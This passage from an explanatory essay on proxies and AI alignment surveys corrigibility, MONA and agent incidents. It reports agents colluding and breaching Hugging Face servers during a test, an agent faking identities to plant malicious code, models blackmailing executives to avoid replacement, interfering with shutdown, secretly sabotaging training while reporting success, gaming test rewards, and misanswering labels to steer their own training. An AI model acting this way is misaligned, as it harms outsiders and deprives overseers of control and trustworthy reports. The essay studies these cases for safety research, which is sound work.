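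It is also unclear what counts as part of a practice. To prove theorems, an AI mathematician might open a programming console, search the web for papers, or strip the Earth for computing power. An AI marriage therapist on Mars might treat its clients impeccably and strip the Earth to become a better therapist. The essay's solution is to add virtues, such as kindness and honesty, that apply to everything an agent does. A kind agent would try to make itself and others kinder, but only by kind means.

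The essay proposes a rule for such an agent. Let $x(a)$ be how kind an action $a$ is, and let $X$ be the total kindness of the agent's later actions. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$f\bigl(x(a)\bigr)+g\bigl(\mathbb E[X\mid a]\bigr),$$

where both $f$ and $g$ are bounded, and $g$ has the narrower range. Suppose $f$ runs from 0 to 10 and $g$ from 0 to 3. A very kind action that does little for the future might score 9 + 1 = 10. A slightly less kind one that does a lot for the future might score 8 + 3 = 11, so the agent would prefer it. A cruel action might score 1 + 3 = 4. The agent would reject it however much kindness it made possible later, because the future can never add more than 3 points. The limit also protects against bad predictions, since an agent that wildly overestimates the future benefits of cruelty still can't justify it.

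This rule is still an objective. The essay concedes that one can describe eudaimonic reasoning as maximising a utility function, even if the function looks unnatural. A proxy that was perfect over policies could therefore include the same concern for how the agent acts. The proposal's contribution is a different suggestion about what to specify.

Its greatest weakness is that somebody still has to specify kindness. The essay suggests starting with a rating, probably from a language model, which would be another proxy. An agent trained on it might learn to flatter people if the rater mistook flattery for kindness. The limit on future value can also do harm. If only a harsh action could stop a deadly epidemic, it might score 2 for immediate kindness and a capped 3 for future value, a total of 5, while a pleasant but useless action scored 7 + 0 = 7. The essay accepts some loss of future kindness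 in abnormal circumstances because an agent that maximised future kindness probably wouldn't have the right idea of kindness. That is reasonable if such emergencies are rare and people can handle them without the agent.

According to the essay, whether developers could train an agent like this depends on several conditions. Rewarding kind actions in some situations has to make the agent kinder in others. Kind actions also have to bring in enough resources for more kind actions. The essay compares this to an actor who does well in a regional theatre and so gets to work with better directors, instead of becoming president first and using the fame to get parts. The agent must be able to improve every skill it needs without becoming less kind. Finally, each trained model should help produce a better rating of kindness for the next round of training.

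The condition about skills seems the most doubtful. The essay points out that a manager can become more effective without becoming ruthless, but an agent that trains by negotiating against rivals may learn that deception works. The essay describes what training would need and reports no experiment, so its claim that eudaimonic agents would be unusually stable is a conjecture.

### Instrumental goals as features of an artefact

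Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, also draws on Aristotle, but keeps ends and means separate. For Aristotle, an oak grows according to its own nature, while a bed has a purpose only because people gave it one. Fourie argues that AI systems are like the bed, because designers, trainers and users impose ends on them, and these ends sometimes conflict.

Once somebody has imposed an end, some means become necessary. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, for example, there must be bricks and beams. Similarly, a system that has to complete a long task where computing power is scarce may need to acquire more, even though nobody told it to. Fourie thinks artefacts ordinarily work this way, so developers can't remove it as they would a software bug.

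Other instrumental behaviour arises by accident. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. A user's harmless request might similarly combine with a system's abilities in a way no designer foresaw. Fourie concludes that developers should manage both kinds of behaviour by choosing ends, limits and surroundings that keep the necessary means acceptable. They could, for example, shorten the system's planning horizon, because a system whose task ends this afternoon has much less need to protect itself than one whose task lasts ten years.

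This advice is sensible, but hypothetical necessity explains less of the harm than it may seem to. A house needs bricks, but they don't have to be stolen. Similarly, an AI system that needs computing power for its task can ask for it, buy it or take it. The need may be unavoidable, but theft is a failure that developers should try to eliminate.

Fourie's account also raises a problem for the eudaimonic agent. If an AI system has no nature of its own, then kindness is one more end that people have imposed on it, and pursuing that end requires certain means. For example, an agent that is supposed to act kindly for many years has to keep running for many years. The essay's rule would stop it from using cruelty to protect itself, but it might still resist shutdown by other means.

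### Rewarding actions instead of results

The simplest way to judge an agent by its actions is to train it to imitate people. A medical system that copies good doctors doesn't search for the action that scores highest on a proxy for health, which removes much of the danger that a flawed proxy would lead it to a monstrous experiment no doctor would consider.

It will also copy the doctors' bad habits, and we can't expect it to find a cure that none of them knows. Over a long task, it may not even imitate them well. If it departs from what a doctor would do in 1% of its steps, its chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. After a mistake, it may face a situation that no doctor in its training data ever faced, and then it has no example to copy.

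Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that lets an agent improve on human conduct while people keep control of its plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards too, so an agent may accept a low reward now to set up a high one later. Under MONA, an agent that takes action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ maximises only

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose steps the overseer expects to be good.

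In one MONA experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote much better programs.

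Suppose a model writes tests and then writes code to pass them. Easy and thorough tests both earn 1 for being valid. The code then earns another 1 if the tests are easy, or 0.6 on average if they are thorough. Ordinary training favours easy tests because their total reward is 2, compared with 1.6 for thorough ones. Under MONA, the reward for the code doesn't affect which tests the model learns to write. If the overseer adds 0.4 for thorough tests and 0.1 for easy ones, the model learns to write thorough tests. If the overseer can't tell them apart, both choices earn the same reward, so training still doesn't push the model towards easy tests.

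This method offers some protection against intermediate misalignment. An agent that planned to close a society's farms and hospitals to rebuild them sooner would need approval for closing the first hospital. It couldn't earn that approval later by showing how well everything turned out.

But the overseer can still be wrong about a single action. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't stop a chatbot from flattering its users, because one flattering answer can earn approval immediately. The agent also has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. And MONA only removes a reward for harmful long-term plans, so an agent that has picked up some other goal during training may still make them.

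An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't understand. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, top players at first thought it looked like a blunder. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so MONA would not have taught it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, which they thought had limited potential for harm.

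An overseer can't judge a new kind of treatment well if it has never seen the results, so developers could improve its judgement by showing it the results of earlier actions. But *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduced one of the original experiments, warns that MONA's protection may weaken as approval depends more on results, until in the extreme case the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. If the overseer rewards a treatment for its results, the agent has a reason to tamper with them.

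### Making corrigibility the only goal

The medical system that predicts 10,000 deaths from its own inspection has a reason to resist the inspection because its goal is to help patients. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would remove that reason by giving the system no goal for patients. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training AI systems with the single overriding objective of empowering designated people to guide, correct and control them.

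Harms wants a corrigible agent to treat itself as possibly flawed, look for its own faults and tell people about them. Willingness to be switched off isn't enough, he explained in an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, because an agent that found shutdown as rewarding as its work might shut itself down at once, or frighten people into switching it off. A corrigible agent would carry out tasks because the people in charge asked it to. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it would still have a reason to defer once it became sure of what people wanted.

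This would prevent many kinds of intermediate misalignment. A corrigible agent asked to end a disease outbreak would have no desire of its own to end it. It would explain its plan, point out that forced vaccination would injure people, and stop if its operators told it to.

Harms thinks corrigibility is a simpler target than human values, and that missing it slightly might also be less dangerous. Suppose training produces an agent that values human flourishing but gives pleasure too much weight. The agent would judge that correcting this mistake makes the future worse, so it would have a reason to hide the mistake. A mostly corrigible agent has a reason to report its faults. If it revealed 80% of its remaining faults in each round of testing and developers fixed them, less than 1% of the original faults would remain after three rounds.

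That calculation depends on the agent being able to see its faults and not acting on them first. In the same interview, Harms imagined an agent that is 99% corrigible and 1% interested in making paperclips. The outcome depends on what those percentages mean. Suppose the agent maximises

$$0.99\,c+0.01\,p,$$

where $c$ is 1 if it obeys and 0 if it escapes, and $p$ measures the paperclips it makes. Obeying scores 0.99 if it makes no paperclips. If $p$ can never exceed 1, escaping scores at most 0.01, so the agent obeys. But if escaping would let it raise $p$ to 1,000, escaping scores 10. An agent can therefore look very close to corrigible and still have an overwhelming reason to escape once it is able to. When asked which part of the agent would win, Harms said that nobody knows, and he called the project "extremely dangerous".

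Yudkowsky's more general objection is that training which makes an agent better at achieving things also teaches it to protect itself from interference. Corrigibility requires the agent to make an exception for certain people, and he expects that exception to break down in unfamiliar situations. Harms accepts that there is pressure toward self-protection but thinks its strength is an open question.

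He has also become less confident that developers could correct a near miss step by step. A small improvement in an agent's behaviour might require a completely different design. Developers who keep fixing the faults they can see may end up with a system whose remaining faults don't appear in the laboratory. Jeremy Gillen, his opponent in *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, doubts that the approach would make a superintelligent system behave better on an early enough attempt.

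Defining corrigibility exactly has also proved difficult. Harms withdrew a formula of his own after noticing that it rewarded an agent for ruining the world. The formula took how well things go in one imagined case and subtracted how well they go in another, in which people's instructions match their real values, as they normally do. The agent could increase the difference by making the second case terrible.

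The Gradient also points out that an agent that tried to maximise its corrigible behaviour over its lifetime might seize power to stop people from making it less corrigible. To avoid this, the agent would have to care about deferring to people now, even when they want to make it less deferential later.

Another problem is that the people in charge may be bad or mistaken. If they told a purely corrigible agent to build a biological weapon, Harms thinks it should check repeatedly that they understood the consequences and then build it. An agent that cared about human flourishing would refuse. The corrigible agent would also carry out forced vaccination if a well-meaning official ignored the warnings about it.

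Harms suggests having the agent follow only what a small group agrees on, perhaps five people whom different governments have chosen for their wisdom. This would make it harder for one corrupt member to misuse the agent, but it wouldn't help much against a mistake they all shared. He says developers should abandon the plan if no trustworthy group exists. Corrigibility therefore leaves the people who give the orders to decide what flourishing requires. They can change their minds more easily than an agent with a fixed objective can, but doing so won't undo any permanent harm they have already ordered.

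As of October 2025, essentially no one had run experiments on corrigibility as a sole goal. Harms thought it would be much wiser to slow the development of powerful AI than to rely on his proposal.

### Replacing a proxy before it fails

A system that accepts correction would make a less ambitious strategy possible. Neth considers using a proxy while it works and then replacing it.

One version, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, relies on what they call sensitivity. For each feature $i$ of the world, this is

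$$\frac{\partial u/\partial s_i}{\partial c/\partial s_i},$$

which is roughly how much true utility an extra unit of resources would add if somebody spent it on that feature. In the example with happiness and beauty, suppose the world has 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty. The sensitivity is about 0.09 for happiness and 0.36 for beauty, so resources would do four times as much good if they went to beauty. Moving them across narrows the gap, which closes at the best state, with about 3.32 of each.

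When there are many features, the designer chooses a proxy made up of only the most and least sensitive ones, and holds the others fixed. As the agent shifts resources between those two, some other feature becomes the most or least sensitive, and the designer changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their Compactness condition, this process leads to the best feasible state.

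Neth objects that this approach requires too much measurement. The designer must be able to measure every feature that might enter the proxy and know how much each adds to true utility. The other features also have to stay constant, which is hard to ensure if nobody can measure them. A designer who could do all this would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies at once is easier and can help, but they may all omit the same unmeasured feature.

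### Stopping when things get worse

In Neth's other version, people let the agent optimise the best proxy they have, stop it when life starts to get worse, and look for a better proxy. This requires much less knowledge, because they need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, not how much each feature contributes to it. The strategy may not reach the best state, or even improve on the starting point, but it can prevent a long decline.

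The loss depends heavily on how soon people learn that true utility is falling. In the earlier example that started with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, true utility peaked at 6.58 and then fell as the agent gave up beauty. If people checked after every stage, they would first see a fall when true utility reached 6 and could stop the agent there. With information one stage late, they would stop it at 5.17. With information two stages late, the agent would already have given up all the beauty.

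People may also misread changes in true value. Neth points out that true value might fall because of a natural disaster or a hostile agent while pursuing the proxy is still doing good, in which case stopping would make things worse. Conversely, a good harvest or a new medicine could hide the damage that pursuing a proxy is doing. Stopping the agent also requires that it let people do so.

Even with perfect measurements and a cooperative agent, people may stop the agent too late to prevent irreversible harm. Suppose an AI system manages a region's irrigation and tries to produce the largest harvest. Harvests rise for years. In the fifth year, the falling water table begins to draw salt into the groundwater, which nobody can then remove. In the eighth year, the wells turn salty and harvests fall. People switch the system off at once, as the strategy requires, but the damage became irreversible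 three years earlier.

Because the damage is permanent, those three years do as much harm as if the system had kept running for much longer, whereas reversible damage would have meant only three years of harm. The strategy works only if people notice the problem and stop the system before the damage becomes permanent. Here, they would have to stop it in the fourth year, when harvests are still rising and the people who depend on them are better off than ever.

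To do that, they need to forecast the groundwater, and their forecast can be wrong in the same ways as the agent's world model. They could stop the system whenever there was a small chance of permanent harm, but they would then give up many harvests that would have done no damage. They could also forbid actions that are hard to reverse, but only if they knew in advance that pumping groundwater was one of them.

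## Where the views part, and what tests and incidents show

Disagreements about perfect proxies are mostly about four questions: how exact a proxy has to be, whether harm counts as misalignment if the true value allows it, whether an agent with a good goal would let people correct it, and whether trained systems have stable terminal goals at all. Since 2025, researchers have tested AI agents in simulations that bear on these questions, and in July 2026 agents took harmful action against real organisations and people during two cybersecurity tests.

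None of these agents had a perfect proxy for human flourishing. They were doing ordinary assigned tasks, such as managing email or solving a security puzzle. The cases show that agents sometimes use harmful means to reach ordinary goals, but not whether an agent with exactly the right goal would do the same.

### How exact the proxy must be

On the strict view, only an exact proxy is guaranteed never to mislead an agent that can adjust its behaviour in small steps. A proxy is good enough on the lenient view if it doesn't badly overrate anything the agent can bring about. Thorstad defends a version of the lenient view using the example of an agent that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. This agent is misaligned, but it is dangerous only if it gives far too little weight to some great harm, or if it could produce enough green tea to outweigh one. If each cup adds 0.001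 to its score and the harm subtracts 5,000, outweighing the harm would take more than five million cups.

The two cybersecurity tests used much cruder scores than this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a proxy as a compressed version of what people want, which gives the same score to behaviour they would judge very differently. For instance, a checker that uses only final answers gives a valid proof the same score as an invented one with the same conclusion.

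OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, asked each agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, so many agents had no honest way to pass. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what some of them did instead. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and some gained access to its servers.

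The agents apparently attacked the company mainly to learn how OpenAI would score them, rather than to steal solutions. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they believed the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its code. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could already have passed by cheating.

This complicates the strict view. The agents behaved as if the proxy were more exact than it was, and that belief gave them a reason to attack. They would have had the same reason if the scorer had checked their methods, as long as they thought they could fool it. An accurate measure of the assigned task would also have left out the harm to Hugging Face, and it might have given no credit to an agent that correctly reported its task was impossible.

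METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain than its account of their actions. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Most transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticises OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

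The other test was a security challenge that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

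| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures don't give a reliable rate for either model, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet this way or deceive people. AISI also can't say when the agents understood they were dealing with the real world.

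Both incidents support the claim that a narrow score can be dangerous when an agent has many options. They don't refute the lenient view, because a score that ignores attacks on outsiders isn't roughly right. To settle the disagreement, researchers need to know how large a proxy's errors are among the outcomes a capable agent can reach. They could choose a task whose true value they can measure afterwards, train agents on proxies of increasing accuracy, and optimise each proxy harder until the true value falls. Serious damage from small errors on many tasks would support the strict view, while damage in proportion to the error would support the lenient one.

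### Whether accepted harm counts as misalignment

The second disagreement is about harm that a perfect proxy would allow, so better proxies wouldn't settle it. Thorstad quotes two definitions of misalignment. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call a goal misaligned if it is undesirable from a human perspective. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives.

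The agent described earlier closes a society's farms and hospitals because the true value favours rebuilding them at once. Its goal isn't misaligned on Ngo and Bales's definition, unless people can reasonably object to the true value itself. Its behaviour isn't misaligned on Carlsmith's definition either, because the closures, even if nobody intended them, don't come from a problem with the objective. To call this agent misaligned, one has to judge it by whether its conduct is acceptable to the people it affects.

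A simulated fraud gives a smaller example. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put AI agents on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered company records in ways that could hide evidence in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it acted against the founder. It passed private information to the lawyer handling the closure and, after the founder had told it to take no further action, warned his investors not to rely on his figures.

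Lynch and colleagues count the warning as a failure. The agent took an irreversible step using private information, and it could have been wrong about the founder. They point out that under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse to help with wrongdoing but should not act as enforcers of the law or morality. Someone who judged only by results might still approve of the warning, since it could have prevented more harm to the investors than it caused anyone else.

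But someone who cares only about results could support those rules too, because agents will sometimes accuse innocent people. The two views give different answers only when everyone agrees that the agent is right about the facts and about what would be best overall. In that case, no test can show whether the model's conduct is misaligned, because people disagree about the standard for judging it.

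Surveys could show how much of the disagreement is about words. Researchers could describe to respondents a case in which harm is accepted, tell them all the consequences, and vary only whether those affected had consented. If respondents objected only when consent was missing, a true value that counted consent might satisfy both sides. If they still objected after accepting that the total was right and already included consent, they would be judging the agent by something other than the total. A survey wouldn't prove them correct, but developers would have to decide whether to build an agent that maximises the true value or one that also obeys fixed limits.

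### Whether an agent with a good goal would accept correction

The off-switch game suggests that an agent's deference to people depends on how sure it is of its own judgement and how often people are wrong. Most experiments with current models can't measure either. They test whether a model with an assigned task will do something harmful to avoid being replaced or overruled.

The best-known tests are in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Sixteen models each played an AI agent with access to a fictional company's email. In the main version, the agent's goal was to serve American interests. It learned that the company had adopted a more global outlook, that an executive would replace it that day with a system that shared this outlook, and that he was having an affair. In another version, the agent had no assigned goal and read in the emails that its successor would have the same priorities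 and perform better. The table shows how often some of the models blackmailed the executive in 100 attempts.

| Model | Assigned goal, successor with the opposite goal | No assigned goal, successor with the same priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |

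GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved roughly as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. They often resisted being replaced by a model that would work against their goal, but rarely resisted otherwise. Claude Opus 4 fits the theory less well because it also resisted a better successor with the same priorities, which an agent that cares only about results should welcome. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the successor's priorities, which would give them a reason to resist. Others simply asserted that self-preservation was important. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes.

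A related test varied the content of the goal. Claude Opus 4 could leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared its assigned goal, and nobody threatened to replace it. It leaked them in 57% of attempts when its goal was to serve American interests, 18% when it was collective welfare, and 2% when it was to put ethical principles first. A goal that covers how the agent acts therefore seems to help a great deal. But collective welfare, the closest of these goals to human flourishing, didn't prevent the leaks. These goals were only short instructions, so we can infer little from the result about an agent whose proxy counted everything people care about.

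Direct prohibitions also reduced harmful behavior but did not eliminate it. In the main version, instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%. In a version where the model also faced replacement, a ban on disclosing confidential information reduced leaks from 96% to 75%.

The researchers built the scenarios to produce bad behaviour, revising the prompts to make misconduct by two Claude models more likely and closing off ethical alternatives. With neither a threat nor a conflict of goals, the models almost never misbehaved. The models may also have suspected they were being tested. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the cases where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. Its statements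 may not have reflected what it would have assumed unprompted, but the results don't support the idea that models misbehave only because they think they are being tested.

Anthropic says its models have had perfect scores on these scenarios since Claude Haiku 4.5, according to the Jerusalem Post. However, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after this training, but in very different situations it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models. Good scores on the original test are therefore weak evidence that a model will accept correction elsewhere.

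In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested shutdown more directly. It gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 early runs, despite instructions to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models also had instructions to finish the problems. In their tests, the interference stopped when they made it clear that allowing the shutdown came first. Palisade later tried clearer instructions on more models and still found interference, in up to 97% of runs.

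Ambiguity therefore seems to explain some of the early results but not all of the later ones. Either way, a model that keeps its computer running to finish some arithmetic problems isn't resisting shutdown for the sake of a good goal.

A 2026 test by Lynch and colleagues comes closer. It placed models in a fictional AI company that planned to train away a model's ability to report on its own inner states. The agent had already objected that this would leave the model unable to withdraw consent, and the project's leader had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one of those, it made the training change ineffective and reported success. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of 20 runs but always told the team.

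These agents overrode people for what looked like an ethical reason, as the agent in the argument would. But the objection came from the story, and the researchers had searched for situations that would produce misconduct. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned that it might be in a test. The test can't show whether the agents were right to object, because nobody knows whether removing the ability would have wronged the fictional model.

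To settle this disagreement, researchers would need agents known to have a good goal, and operators who are sometimes right and sometimes wrong to stop them. They could then see whether the agents accept a mistaken order, and how their behaviour changes as obeying it does more harm. Current tests can't do this, because nobody knows what goals the models have.

### Whether trained systems have stable terminal goals

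A model may not have a goal that stays the same across situations. A February 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* is about whether AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing goals that nobody intended, or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. The argument about intermediate misalignment assumes an agent with a final aim, so it would apply only loosely to a system that fails in the second way.

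Some of the best evidence for something like a stable goal comes from a labelling task. Lynch and colleagues gave models records of another AI system refusing an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether that system had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that developers would use the "no" cases to train future models not to behave this way, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly answered yes in 74.4% of its 90 attempts. When the prompt said that developers would use the "yes" cases instead, it answered wrongly only 3.3% of the time.

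The records were the same in both conditions, so the model's answers depended on their likely effect on future training. A stricter definition of "following instructions" reduced the wrong answers, but models did not always give the right answer instead. Wrong answers from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but it now gave no valid answer in 75.6% of its attempts, usually because it refused. It seems to have kept its objection but acted on it by refusing openly instead of answering falsely. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong answers, but the researchers had chosen records about issues that Claude models often treat as important.

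Other evidence suggests that models' goals depend heavily on context. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in one scenario when the prompt gave the AI agent a name other than Claude. They think that in unfamiliar situations, a model may treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and act as a fictional AI would. To test this, they trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories in which AI systems behaved well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

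Researchers compared ways of teaching Claude Sonnet 4 by example. Training it on thousands of cases in which an AI agent declined to do something unethical reduced misconduct on similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, misconduct fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical problems worked equally well with far less data.

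If changing a name can change how an agent behaves, it may be a mistake to look for a single terminal goal behind everything it does. But the success of these methods doesn't by itself show that models lack goals, because further training could also change a goal that is stable during use.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack give mixed evidence too. They worked towards passing scores for days, apparently pursuing a goal. But some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do. METR thinks the agents had a general inclination to help one another, and a researcher told its investigators that training had taught them to cooperate in some situations. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. METR's remit didn't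 include how training had produced these tendencies.

Researchers could settle the question by testing a language model as Brown and Young tested small agents in mazes, using its choices in some situations to predict its choices in new ones. The new situations should change the agent's name and role, and the style of the story, but keep the outcomes the same. If the predictions held up, the model would have something close to a stable goal, but if they failed whenever the story changed, "terminal goal" would be a poor description of what training had produced.

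### An experiment that could isolate the argument

Each of these cases has several possible causes of harm. A simulation could separate them if its designers defined the true value and gave the agent exactly that as its reward.

In a hypothetical simulation of a town in a drought, an agent can negotiate for water or seize a well. The designers define the true value as the total benefit to the residents over the whole run, minus 40 for every well the agent takes without the owner's consent. All the numbers are invented.

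| Policy | Benefit to residents | Wells taken without consent | True value | Water in the tank at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | 80 | 0 | 80 | 9 |
| Seize a well | 90 | 1 | 50 | 10 |

In the basic version, the agent's reward equals the true value, its world model is correct, and it chooses its policy by exact calculation. It must negotiate, because 80 is more than 50. This result follows from the theory, so the basic version mainly checks that the designers built the simulation correctly. The researchers would then change one thing at a time.

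1. **World model.** The agent wrongly predicts a 90% chance that the owner will consent to losing the well. It expects a penalty of only 4, so it values seizing the well at 86 and seizes it.
2. **Scoring of the route.** The reward counts only the water in the tank at the end. Seizing the well scores 10 and negotiating scores 9, so the agent seizes it.
3. **Training signal.** The agent learns by trial and error with the correct reward, but in all its training towns the policy with the highest true value also leaves the fullest tank. If it learns to fill the tank instead of helping the residents, it will seize the well in the new town.

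All three agents seize the well, but the researchers would know which fault was responsible in each case. They could also make each fault larger or smaller to see how quickly harm increases. They could combine the faults too, since two that are harmless separately might do serious damage together. With each fault either present or absent, there are eight versions to compare.

Small changes to the simulation would address the four disagreements. The researchers could add errors of known size to the reward to study how exact a proxy must be. They could also produce accepted harm by making the drought so severe that negotiating was worth only 40. Seizing the well, worth 50, would then be the best policy, and they could ask people whether an agent that seized it was misaligned.

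To study correction, the researchers could add an operator who sometimes stops the agent by mistake. Suppose the operator wrongly orders the agent to do nothing, an outcome worth 0. If the true value includes no penalty for disobedience, a perfect agent that knows this will ignore the order and negotiate. If the true value subtracts 100 for disobedience, the agent will obey. The researchers could check whether trained agents do the same, and whether they still obey in towns unlike those they trained in. Testing in those towns would also show whether the agents' goals were stable.

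The researchers should run the experiment both with small networks trained from scratch and with language-model agents. Small networks would have no earlier training to confuse the results, but we might learn little from them about more capable systems. Language models would have habits from earlier training, and they might suspect a test or treat the town as a game, so even a prompt that described the true value exactly wouldn't ensure that they pursued it.

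Even a clear result would apply only to a value the designers had made up. If a trained agent harmed no one in the basic version, that would be evidence that a perfect proxy can be enough under those conditions, but it wouldn't show that anyone could write such a proxy for real people.
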